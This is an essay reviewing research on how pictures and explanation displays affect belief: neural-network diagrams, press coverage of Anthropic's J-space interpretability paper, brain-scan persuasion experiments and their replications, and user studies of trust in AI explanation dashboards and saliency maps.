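These colours reveal structure. Hydrogen and sulphur light both look red to the eye, so a picture in natural colour would hide where one gas gives way to the other. If the nebula had less glowing oxygen, the picture would have less blue. But viewers who don't know the colour code may think they would see those colours up close, and the upright pillars can make the gas look solid.

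In a picture of a neural network, giving each family of features its own colour can make a real pattern visible, while a glow or a sense of vast depth adds only mood. Astronomers can check a Hubble picture against the separate exposures used to make it. Someone looking at a print of a neural network usually has no such record to check.

### What diagrams and stock images show about their makers

Even plain technical diagrams can convey ideas that don't come from data. In *Introduction to ‘Blueprints for Intelligence’*, Philipp Schmitt argues that drawings of neural networks show how their makers think about intelligence. His collection begins with the 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced the artificial neuron. McCulloch's daughter Taffy drew the neurons as triangles that recall anatomical drawings of brain cells. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt drew the Perceptron, an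 early network that recognised shapes, with a square "retina". Later researchers replaced most neurons with an ellipsis, then drew a whole layer as a rectangle or box. Recent diagrams look like engineering flowcharts.

Schmitt sees this as a move away from the brain as a model for AI. Rosenblatt's case supports this well, because Rosenblatt also wrote that the Perceptron was mainly a model of the brain. The disappearing neurons are weaker evidence, since nobody could draw every neuron in a modern network, whatever they believed about intelligence. Schmitt admits that he chose the diagrams somewhat by chance and favoured those that were the first in their style, which would make changes of style stand out.

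Most of these diagrams show a network's design. Adding a layer would change the diagram, but retraining the same network on X-rays instead of photos of dogs would not, so the diagram can't support a claim about what the network has learned.

Schmitt is much more critical of the pictures that usually accompany news about AI, such as film robots and blue brains filled with circuitry or binary code. He considers them harmful as well as irrelevant, because they lead people to worry about robot overlords instead of problems such as bias. He also objects that the brains imply intelligence works best without a body. These criticisms are plausible, but Schmitt doesn't measure the harm. He prefers technical diagrams, partly because most people can't relate to a diagram as they can to a robot.

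### J-space, from paper to press

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found a "J-space" inside Claude. The research paper's title, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that many parts of the brain can use.

The researchers looked for activations that affect what Claude might say later. They calculated how a tiny change at one layer would alter the final layer, both at the same token and at every later one, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gave a matrix J for each layer, which they used to turn an activation vector h into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

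scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the model's output matrix, norm rescales the vector, and softmax converts the results into positive numbers that add up to one. The researchers read the highest-scoring words as a description of h. Each word has its own direction, and the J-space consists of the vectors built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

It is therefore not a separate place in the network. Suppose two neurons have activations of −13 and 16, and the direction for "spider" is (0.6, 0.8). Then

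(−13, 16) = (3, 4) + (−16, 12)

where (3, 4) is the part along the "spider" direction and (−16, 12) is everything else. Both parts use both neurons. The first makes up 25/425 of the vector's squared length, or about 6%. In Claude, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport, "Soccer" topped the list just before Claude gave that answer, and swapping in the direction for "Rugby" changed the answer to rugby. They also split the vectors for various concepts into the small part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. This is strong evidence that the J-space part controls what Claude reports in such tasks.

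Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a post for a wider audience, covers many of the same experiments in more vivid language. Patterns "light up", and Claude can have a word "on its mind". The post says clearly that the results don't show whether Claude has experiences. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), published the same day, includes a similar caveat under a headline that suggests a room for thinking. Tahir (2026), in *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*, calls the J-space "brain-like", and the headline of Tom's Guide's *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'* describes Claude as having its "own brain space".

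| Phrase | What it suggests | What the researchers measured or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pattern "lights up" (Anthropic) | A region switching on, as in a brain scan | A word's score or rank at one layer and token |
| "Its own space to ponder" (Axios) | A separate place where thinking happens | A small part of activations that the whole network shares |
| A "window" into thought (Gurnee and colleagues) | A clear view of everything inside | Lists of single tokens, mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers |
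| "Deleting the J-space entirely" (Anthropic) | Nothing of it remains | Removal of its most active contents at each point in the text |

Anthropic writes that Claude's workspace consists almost entirely of words, and suspects that this is because Claude can only produce words. This impression comes partly from the basic method used to read the workspace, which can only return items from the model's vocabulary and so would give a list of words whatever else the workspace contained. Anthropic acknowledges that the method misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token.

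Other coverage was more careful. Heaven (2026), in *Anthropic found a hidden space where Claude puzzles over concepts*, reminded readers twice that Claude isn't a person and compared the method to a flashlight that leaves much of a room dark. Tom McGrath of Goodfire pointed out in the same article that the method may miss things that are present. Anthropic invited commentary from Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), they found several close similarities to the human workspace, but also discussed the limits of those similarities and proposed more tests.

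The illustrations had much less to do with the results. *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* (Martindale, 2026) appeared with a blocky face and a "galaxy brain", and *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) appeared with a black cube that has a thought bubble. Neither picture would have looked different if the Rugby experiment had failed. A thought bubble also implies that somebody is having the thought, which the experiments didn't test.

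Bergmann reports that people often took Anthropic to be claiming that its models are conscious. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 titled its article *Claude的脑子里，也长出了一块「意识」* (a piece of "consciousness" has grown in Claude's brain). The article's summary makes the opposite mistake, saying that Anthropic thinks real consciousness in AI is still far away. Anthropic had said only that its experiments couldn't settle the question.

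The pictures may have contributed to these misunderstandings, but the words alone could easily explain them. Axios counted more than 200 uses of "conscious" in the paper. No known experiment has tested whether artistic renderings like these, or those of DeepDream, change people's belief in an interpretability claim. Researchers could test this by giving readers the same article with a thought bubble, a list of scored words or no picture, then asking them whether the J-space is a separate part of the network and whether the study showed that Claude has experiences.

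## Do brain images and charts make scientific claims more believable?

Psychologists have tested whether pictures make science stories more convincing by giving people a story with a brain scan, another picture or no picture, then asking how convincing it was.

### Brain scans beside news stories

McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave 156 students three one-page articles about invented brain studies. Each article drew a conclusion that its data didn't support. In one, watching television and doing arithmetic both activated the temporal lobe, so the article concluded that television improves maths skills. Every student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with text alone. They rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning in each made sense. Articles with brain images got the highest ratings, and articles with bar graphs were rated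 no higher than those with text alone.

The result might have arisen because a brain image is more intricate than a bar graph. To test this, a second experiment had 128 students read one article with a brain image and another with a colourful contour map of brain activation, which few lay people would recognise as a brain. Students again rated the article with the brain image higher, although the difference passes the usual 5% threshold only with a one-sided test. The third experiment gave 108 students a real BBC story, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", and included a brain scan for only some of them. Those who saw the scan agreed more with the conclusion that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector, but they were no more likely to think the headline was a good summary.

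The effects in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations, which psychologists consider small to medium. McCabe and Castel suggested that brain scans are persuasive because they give abstract mental processes a physical basis.

Martha Farah and Cayce Hook objected to the comparison, as Vice's *The seductive allure of neuroskepticism* explains. They argued that a scan shows the location of activity better than a bar graph does, so the students may have been right to find it more convincing. The scan could justify more confidence that television and arithmetic activate the same region, but not that television improves maths.

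### Ten replications and a comparison with photographs

In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) report that they wanted to build on the finding but had trouble reproducing it. They then repeated the BBC experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with a total of 1,971 people. When they pooled their results with the original ones, the scan raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment. The average would rise by 0.07 if seven people in a hundred moved up one point and nobody else changed their answer.

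These replications measure the effect very precisely, but only for one article. *Look Again* (Hook and Farah, 2013) compared brain scans with ordinary photographs and bar charts, using six other texts and 988 people. In the first experiment, people found the research more interesting with a scan (78 out of 100, against 70 with a photograph or chart) but didn't rate its reasoning significantly higher. The difference in interest disappeared in the two larger experiments. In the largest, average agreement with the conclusions was 3.72 out of 5 with scans, 3.74 with photographs and 3.67 with charts.

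Every group in Hook and Farah's experiments saw a picture with the text. The experiments are therefore good evidence that brain scans are no more persuasive than other pictures, but they can't show whether adding any picture to a text makes it more persuasive.

Brain images may still have an effect when people can compare versions with and without them. In *Fooled by the Brain* (2013), Schweitzer, Baker and Risko found that a brain image raised ratings by about half a standard deviation if people had just seen a version without one, but made no difference if they saw the brain image first. McCabe and Castel's first two experiments also let people compare versions, but someone reading the news normally sees only one version of a story.

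### Neuroscience in words

Irrelevant neuroscience in the text has a more reliable effect. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, such as the "curse of knowledge," in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. A bad one merely repeated that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some versions also attributed the curse to frontal lobe circuitry identified by brain scans, which added nothing to either explanation.

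Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. Adding neuroscience information raised ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not among 48 experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when the information was added.

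Michael and colleagues also ran five replications of this study, with about 800 people. Pooled with the original, they showed an increase of 0.40 points (interval 0.23 to 0.57) on a seven-point scale for bad explanations. So the brain-image replications didn't fail simply because the public had become sceptical of neuroscience. Michael and colleagues suggest that the BBC article may already have contained enough neuroscience to persuade people, leaving little for a scan to add. An experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues supports this. People preferred explanations with irrelevant neuroscience text, but adding a brain image to that text had no further effect, as Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) report in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*.

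Väth and colleagues ran a preregistered online replication in which 430 people, from school pupils to neuroscience professors, gave 1,624 ratings of explanations. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Unlike the original study, the replication found no clear sign that the neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones. In their classroom experiment, which collected ratings from 887 students over several years, a good explanation of the curse of knowledge averaged 0.83 without irrelevant brain circuitry and 0.28 with it, on a scale from −2 to 2. The classroom experiment used only this finding, and ratings in the online study varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations, so an experiment with a single finding can easily give an untypical result.

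A 2024 meta-analysis by Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin, which Väth and colleagues cite, combined 60 experiments on whether irrelevant neuroscience, in words or pictures, makes claims more believable. The average effect was 0.25 standard deviations, though the true effect may be smaller because some null results seem to have gone unpublished. Text had a stronger effect than images.

The effect also depended on what the experimenters asked. It averaged 0.28 for people's satisfaction with an explanation, its perceived quality or their sense of understanding it, but only 0.09 for whether they were convinced. Bennett and McLaughlin noticed this difference after seeing the data, and 11 of the 18 experiments about being convinced used the same BBC story, though the other seven also found very weak effects. So people may find an explanation more satisfying, and feel that they understand it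 better, without believing its conclusion any more.

### A bar chart for a cold remedy

A 2014 study by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink found a much larger effect for charts. Participants read about an invented drug trial in which colds fell by "40 percent (from 87 to 47 percent)", as quoted in The New York Times' *A Persuasive Chart Showing How Persuasive Charts Are*. According to the column, 68% of those who read only the text believed that the drug reduced illness, compared with 97% of those who also saw a chart with one bar for each percentage.

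Tal and Wansink attributed the increase to the chart's association with science, not to better understanding. In their abstract, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Charts are persuasive*, they report that a chemical formula also increased belief in a drug, and that graphs had more effect on people who believed more strongly in science.

But the chart may also have made the trial easier to understand. A fall from 87% to 47% is a drop of 40 percentage points but a relative reduction of 46%, so the description was confusing. Two bars make the size of the difference obvious. Someone who believed in the drug only after seeing the chart might have been responding sensibly to evidence they had missed in the text.

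Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, tested this explanation in four replications with 623 people. Adding a chart to the text seemed to improve understanding, though probably only very slightly. It did not make the text more persuasive, and sometimes made it less so.

The original paper remains in the literature but is weak evidence. In March 2018, Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* reported that the journal hadn't retracted it. Tal, who had designed, run and analysed the study, told Discover that he still believed in it. By that September, journals had retracted 13 of Wansink's papers, according to Yeager's *JAMA Journals Retract Six Papers by Cornell Researcher*. The failed replications are a better reason for doubt than those retractions, which don't show that anything was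 wrong with the chart data. The jump from 68% to 97% is not a reliable guide to the typical effect of adding a chart.

### Photographs that make claims feel true

Other pictures do seem to make claims more believable without providing evidence. In 2012 Eryn Newman and four colleagues showed people the names of celebrities, some with a photograph of the celebrity at work. One group judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and another judged "This famous person is dead". When the name was unfamiliar, the photograph made people more likely to answer "true" in both groups, although it couldn't be evidence for both claims. Photographs also made general-knowledge claims seem truer, such as the claim that giraffes are the only mammals that can't jump. Verbal information about the celebrities had a similar effect, so the effect isn't unique to pictures.

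A likely reason, according to Michael and colleagues, is that a picture can make related ideas come to mind more easily, and people take that ease as a sign that a claim is familiar and true. They speculate that a scan of the frontal lobes doesn't have this effect because many readers don't know where the frontal lobes are, so the scan may help them no more than an ink blot would. The experiments also differed in design. Each of Newman's participants saw some names with photographs and some without, and scans were also more effective when people could make this kind of comparison.

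### Why a scan isn't a photograph

In her 2007 article *Are Neuroimages Like Photographs of the Brain?*, the philosopher Adina Roskies argues that brain scans are much less direct than they seem. A scan comes at the end of a long series of measurements and inferences, but it seems as direct as a photograph, which people can usually understand without knowing much about cameras. Roskies calls the separation between the image and the brain activity it is meant to reveal "inferential distance".

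Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in neural activity by a few seconds. Software corrects for head movements and usually fits each brain to a standard template. It then compares the signal during two tasks and colours the places where the difference passes a statistical threshold. A coloured patch marks a difference between the tasks, so an uncoloured area may still be very active in both. Researchers choose the comparison and the threshold, and a careless choice can produce coloured patches where there is no brain activity, as happened in a scan of a dead salmon.

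In *Picturing Personhood* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Dumit studied how brain scans acquire meaning outside the laboratory. McCabe and Castel summarise his argument that scans suggest there are different kinds of people, such as normal and depressed, with different patterns of brain activity. A magazine that prints one scan of each doesn't show how much scans vary within each group, or how many depressed people have scans that look like the "normal" one.

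The failed replications don't refute Roskies or Dumit. Someone can mistake a scan for a photograph of thought and still not find the accompanying article any more convincing. None of these experiments tested what people thought the colours meant.

### Predictions for pictures of neural networks

If people respond to pictures of networks as they do to brain scans, a picture should do very little to make an article more believable when the text already describes the finding. The same would probably be true of the thought bubble beside a story about J-space. Technical language about the network may have more effect. For example, "The model got the sum wrong because its arithmetic circuit failed" mostly restates the error, but lay readers might find it more satisfying than the same explanation with no mention of a circuit. The neuroscience experiments suggest that such language would affect readers'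 sense of understanding more than their beliefs.

Optimised images may be more like Newman's photographs than like brain scans, because they often contain things anyone can recognise. A picture full of dog faces easily brings dogs to mind, which could make "this neuron detects dogs" feel true even if the neuron responds to fur. Researchers could test this by showing people the same claim with the neuron's own optimised image, a dog picture from another neuron, or no picture.

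Inferential distance also differs between brains and neural networks. Researchers can read a network's activations exactly, whereas brain imaging often relies on an indirect signal such as blood oxygen. But researchers still have to turn those activations into a picture and a label, and a reader who knows the numbers are exact may assume the label is equally certain.

Expertise might also offer less protection when the pictures show a neural network. Neuroscientists could often recognise irrelevant neuroscience, but experts in Borowski and colleagues' study were no better than lay people at using optimised images to predict a network's activations.

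The biggest difference is that the pictures in the brain-scan and chart experiments mostly repeated the text, while a feature dashboard or an attribution graph may contain the main evidence for a claim. Readers can therefore have good reason to believe the claim more after seeing it. To test whether their belief is warranted, an experiment would need to include both true and false claims about networks and check whether the pictures help people tell them apart.

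## Do explanation displays make people trust a model more than they should?

In experiments on AI explanations, researchers usually show people a model's decisions with or without an explanatory display, then record how often they follow the model and how much they say they trust it. Correll and colleagues ran such an experiment with a model that deserves very little trust. It predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, which US lawyers normally need to practise. Its only rule is to predict that Black men fail and everyone else passes.

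On a dataset of about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, this rule is 93.7% accurate. Predicting a pass for everyone would be more accurate, at 94.8%, because almost everyone in the dataset passed.

### Three dashboards for one unfair model

Each participant saw one of three dashboards. The smallest showed who had built the model, the candidate's profile and the model's decision. The second added accuracy statistics. The third also had charts of how the candidate compared with others and short profiles of the three most similar candidates.

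Everything on the dashboards was true, but Correll and colleagues had chosen it to mislead. The model's predictions for similar candidates might have revealed that it fails every Black man, so they showed those candidates' real exam results instead. They showed every characteristic in the dataset, although the model used only race and gender. They also left out standard statistics that would have exposed the model's rule.

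Participants judged whether eight candidates would pass. After the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, the three groups had 28, 27 and 28 members. People with the fullest dashboard agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups, a difference of about one candidate in eight. They also followed the model more often when it was wrong, with an over-reliance rate of 89.3% compared with 75.3%. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the smallest dashboard. The middle group's score of 20.1 did not differ significantly from either.

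The results for fairness are weaker. On a seven-point scale, people with the smallest dashboard rated the model 3.9 for fairness across race, while both other groups rated it 4.8. Answers about gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. The race result is significant at the usual 5% level, but would not be after correcting for the four questions asked. The paper's summary describes people as more likely to rate the model as fair and unbiased, which is a broader claim than its evidence supports. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the smallest dashboard raised problems with race or gender, a larger share than in the other groups, though nobody in any group worked out the rule.

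The similar candidates gave participants some real evidence about who passes. Most had probably passed, as almost everyone in the dataset did, and a participant who predicted a pass because of this would agree with the model about anyone except a Black man. Some of the extra agreement may therefore have come from participants' own reasoning about the candidates, though this explains the higher trust ratings less well. The experiment also can't show which panel mattered, because each dashboard contained everything in the one before it. Nor can it show whether the fullest dashboard would have raised trust in a fair model by more, since no group saw one.

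### Trust junk

Wall, Matzen and colleagues introduced the term "trust junk" in *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*. It refers to a visualisation used to raise trust that has no meaningful connection with the model or its data. They modelled the term on "chart junk", the decoration that some designers add to graphs.

Wall and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and identified nine common claims about what affects trust in an AI system. The proposed factors include high accuracy, information about who made the system, several views of the data, an attractive design and the chance to interact with the model. They compare such design choices to knobs that a designer can turn up too far. For example, a truthful accuracy figure can give people reasonable expectations of a model, but it can also make them overlook its errors or doubt their own judgement. A dishonest designer could also inflate the figure.

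By that definition, the panels in the bar-exam experiment aren't quite junk. The accuracy figure described the model and the exam results were real, but they had little bearing on whether the model was fair. A reader who checked every number on the dashboard would have found no errors, which makes this case harder to catch than a meaningless picture.

The nine claims also describe what can affect trust rather than what usually does, because Wall and colleagues selected papers that reported an effect. Some of the findings conflict. For example, letting people interact with a model raised trust in several studies but lowered it in another, perhaps because people who corrected the model noticed more of its errors.

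### Empty explanations and random heat maps

Wall and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that added no information raised trust as much as informative ones did. This is what we would expect if people respond to the mere presence of an explanation, and Wall and colleagues compare it to a placebo effect. But they also cite experiments in which real explanations had no effect on trust or reduced it, so the placebo effect can't be universal.

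Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested bad explanations on a larger scale. Their 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs of faces. Most groups also saw the guess of a neural network, and some saw a saliency map as well. The network's guesses were the same for everyone, and only the maps varied:

- Good maps came from the network that had made the guesses, and mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face, and the area around the mouth and nose.
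- Spurious maps came from a second network, which had learned to use the brightness of the background, and often marked both face and background.
- Random maps had nothing to do with either network and put blobs of colour near the edge of the photograph.

Afterwards, participants rated how reasonable and easy to understand the explanations were. Good maps scored 5.37 out of 7, spurious maps 5.05 and random maps 4.71. Random maps scored only about two-thirds of a point lower than good ones, even though they missed the face. The rating is harder to interpret because it combined two questions, and someone could find a random map easy to understand but still think it wrong.

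Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close each person's guess was to the network's. None of the maps changed this significantly compared with showing the network's guess alone, but the confidence intervals include effects large enough to matter. Good maps could have brought people's guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the network's, and random maps could have pushed them up to 1.48 years further away. So the result doesn't show that random maps raise trust or rule out that they lower it somewhat.

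It isn't clear that people should have trusted the network less. The random maps were false, but the guesses beside them came from the better network, and seeing those guesses reduced people's average error from 10.0 years to about 8.4. One participant noticed that the explanation "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but accepted the ages because they seemed mostly plausible, which was sensible in this experiment. In a hospital, though, a doctor may not find out for months whether a diagnosis was right, so a map that doesn't highlight the lungs might be the only warning available.

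### What 68 experiments with saliency maps found

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, including the one on age. The review covers what people did with the maps, not how much they said they trusted the model. Of the 47 studies that compared showing a map with showing no explanation, 55% found that maps helped, 30% found that they hurt and 70% found no effect. These figures add up to more than 100% because a study could have several results, for example if maps helped with one kind of image and hurt with another. The percentages also don't reflect how large the effects were.

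Several of these studies suggest over-trust. When a map highlights an informative part of an image, people tend to infer that the model is right. Maps can make people agree with a model more often without making their answers more accurate, and in some studies people copied more of the model's errors. In one study, maps made people more likely to accept the model's low-confidence predictions and less likely to accept its high-confidence ones.

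But maps often helped people find certain faults. In two studies, people who saw maps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale and more willing to recommend a normal one. The maps therefore moved trust in the right direction for both models rather than simply raising it, although participants still didn't fully reject the biased model.

Müller attributes much of this variation to the task. A map shows where in an image a model's evidence came from, which can help people discover that the model relied on the wrong part. But in one study, maps didn't always help people tell whether a model had used the content of an image or its caption. A map also doesn't show why a model confused two species of fox, since the map for the wrong species may look almost the same as the map for the right one. People who had to classify an image themselves rarely did better with a map, probably because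 they could already see where to look.

### Displays that reveal or hide a fault

An explanation should lower trust if it reveals that a model is unfair. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) found this with 818 people and a model that favoured men when recommending who should get a loan. Participants saw its decisions about seven cases, including a man and a woman whose listed details differed only in sex but who received different decisions.

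The first part of the study compared six displays from popular software. Some showed a number for how much age, education or sex had affected a decision, and others left people to work it out. People who understood the decisions better tended to trust the model less, although the correlation was modest (−0.28). A statistical analysis suggests this happened because they noticed the model's bias. After accounting for perceived bias, understanding had no detectable effect on trust.

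Kaufman and colleagues then changed one thing at a time, and measured the effects in standard deviations.

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding explicit numbers to a display that lacked them | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the unfair model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a busier display in place of a simpler one, with the same unfair model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

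The second change meets the test for warranted trust that Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg proposed, since the model improved and trust rose. The third change, to a busier display, fails the test because trust rose nearly half as much as it did when the model became fairer, even though the model had not improved. The display let people open graphs of how the decision would change if, for example, the applicant were older, and this made the bias less noticeable.

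These results fit those for the bar-exam model, where extra panels also seemed to draw attention away from a simple fault. But adding explicit numbers lowered trust because the numbers made the bias easier to see, so a display with more information doesn't always make people trust a model more.

The participants may have been unusually alert to bias because the displays listed sex as one of only a few characteristics. Some considered even the fairer model discriminatory for that reason. People also trusted the model about 1.26 standard deviations more when they expected it to give them a loan, or when they agreed that it should refuse them one. This effect was far larger than that of any change to the display.

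In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) studied how people weigh fairness against performance. Participants repeatedly chose which of two models should invest their money. For example, a fair model might return 50% to both men and women, while a biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women, for a higher average of 60%. In the first experiment, the 1,326 participants chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when they read the returns as text and 34.8% when they saw bar charts.

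Gaba and colleagues suggest, based on people's comments, that numbers in a sentence make it easy to calculate the gap between men and women, while a chart draws attention to the tallest bar. Their second experiment casts some doubt on how general this is. It used 410 people, eight versions of the text and four of the chart, but only two sizes of gap. People chose the fair model slightly more often with charts (42.7%) than with text (41.0%). The difference is too small to mean much, and its reported significance is unreliable because the test treated resampled copies of the answers as new data. Gaba and colleagues object to comparing the two experiments, since the first covered many more gaps. Even so, we can't assume that text will make people choose the fairer model in a new case.

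A warning had a much larger effect. In the third experiment, 209 people saw bar charts, some with the note "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above one of the models. Without a note, people chose the fair model 38.0% of the time. That share rose to 54.2% when the note was above the biased model and fell to 25.4% when it was above the fair one. Many people apparently believed the false note even though the bars contradicted it.

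None of these choices necessarily shows over-trust. Someone who picks the biased model may understand it perfectly and prefer the higher return. Participants also received the same pay whatever they chose, so preferring fairness cost them nothing. The false warnings are better evidence of a problem, because they changed people's choices without giving them any accurate information.

### Cleaner maps and more text

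Designers often try to make explanations less cluttered. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) did this by changing how they trained the image classifier itself. They trained one version normally and a second on images altered to fool it, which tends to produce cleaner saliency maps. They trained a third like the second, but added a step that blurs some of the network's internal activations. Then they showed 65 graduate students maps from all three, without identifying the models, and asked whether each map made them trust the model's classification.

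Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.02 for the normal model, 3.08 for the second and 3.14 for the third. Students complained that the normal model's maps were noisy or highlighted irrelevant pixels. They praised the third model's maps for matching the object better.

| | Normal training | Trained on altered images | Altered images and blurring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust in the classification, out of 5 | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
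| Accuracy on ordinary images | 90–91% | 80–81% | 80–81% |
| Accuracy on images altered to fool the model | 5–10% | 54–68% | 54–67% |
| Faithfulness of the maps | 0.20–0.22 | 0.21–0.23 | 0.23–0.24 |

The students put more trust in models that made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images, though they couldn't have known this from the maps. Their preference was partly justified, because the same models did far better on images altered to fool a model. But trust rose by a full point while faithfulness improved only slightly. Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the pixels each map ranked highest and checking how quickly the model's accuracy fell. The students seem to have responded mainly to how clean the maps looked and how well they fitted the object. Those are poor grounds for trust, because a map that outlines the object may come from a method that doesn't depend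 on what the model learned.

Adding words to a picture can also raise trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* reports a study in which 128 people rated seven explanatory displays twice, once alone and once with text about them written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised average agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Results were very similar among the 75 participants who passed all the attention checks.

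In a mediation analysis, the gain in understanding accounted for nearly all of the gain in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points). But people rated their own understanding on a single question, and nobody tested whether it was correct. People who liked a display more in general might have rated both their trust and their understanding higher.

The text also went beyond explaining the pictures, because the researchers had instructed the language model to present the display as support for a human decision and to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about a circuit-board inspection system, for example, ended with an earlier study's finding that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust such a system more, but people could have learned it without looking at the heat map. A fairer comparison would have put the same accuracy figure beside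 the unexplained picture. Including some models that don't work would also help show whether a fluent explanation raises trust in those as well.

More elaborate charts don't necessarily improve understanding. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a model's prediction among its inputs. If the average predicted price of a house is $200,000, the number of rooms might add $30,000 and the local crime rate might subtract $10,000, giving a prediction of $220,000. A bar chart shows the two contributions separately. A waterfall plot starts each bar where the last one ended, to show how they add up. A force plot puts the contributions in a single strip, with those that raise the price on one side and those that lower it on the other.

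Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested 546 people on these charts. Overall, people did no better with waterfall plots than with bar charts, even though some questions were about how the contributions add up. They did worse with force plots in the first of two experiments, mainly when a force plot was the first chart they saw, but results for a redesigned version in the second experiment were closer to those for the other charts. People who found a chart more informative also tended to answer more questions correctly, so a feeling of understanding is some evidence of actual understanding. In the loan study, too, people's ratings of their own understanding were modestly correlated with their scores (0.33).

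### Does expertise protect people?

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists, who build models and use explanation displays in their work, could recognize a misleading display. They first watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each had a tutorial and one of two common tools, either SHAP or a type of model whose workings people can plot directly.

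The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the dataset. This is a realistic mistake because data scientists often fill in missing values with an average. The change made the model's predictions jump at exactly 38, which the tool showed as a spike in a graph.

| Problem in the data or model | Data scientists who identified it |
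| --- | --- |
| Missing ages replaced with the average | 4 of 11 |
| One job category entered under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours split into arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, which may not fit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Possible improvements based on 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants did best on the age of the data, which a data scientist could question without any chart. They did much worse on the four problems the researchers had built into the data, which the displays should have helped them find. The counts come from very few people, and because everyone used a tool, the results don't show that the displays made anyone less observant.

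Kaur and colleagues then studied the same issues on a larger scale by surveying 197 data scientists. They conclude that data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, partly because the tools produced visualisations and were publicly available. Few people could accurately describe what the visualisations showed. Many leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious, including when the researchers had manipulated the explanations so that they made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less often, which is the study's best evidence that expertise helps.

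Other studies found less benefit from expertise. In one experiment that Müller reviews, saliency maps led medical experts to diagnose disease in healthy images. Collaris and colleagues found that people who reported more knowledge of AI considered the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. That effect was very small and appeared only when the researchers combined their two experiments, so it is better evidence that general knowledge of AI helps little here than that it does harm. The 65 students who preferred cleaner maps all had at least a year's experience in computer vision.

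The effect of added text varied less consistently with experience. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, people who seldom used explanation tools gained more trust from the text than frequent users, whose ratings had started higher and had less room to rise. But people who used AI more often in daily life, and those with higher degrees, gained more trust than others.

Expertise means very different things in these studies. A radiologist knows what pneumonia looks like but may not know how a saliency map works, and a data scientist may know how to train a model but not what a particular chart leaves out. Knowing how the display can fail is most likely to help. Researchers' continued use of t-SNE and UMAP for unsuitable tasks suggests that even they don't always know this about their own tools.

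### What these experiments counted as trust

The studies counted several kinds of answers and behaviour as "trust". Only some of them varied the quality of the model, which is necessary to show whether people trust better models more.

| Study | What counted as trust | Did people see better and worse models? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correll and colleagues | Agreement with the model, and a trust score | No, the model was always unfair |
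| Chu and colleagues | Distance between a person's guess and the model's | No, only the maps varied |
| Gaba and colleagues | Which of two models people chose to invest with | Yes, each pair had a fair and a biased model |
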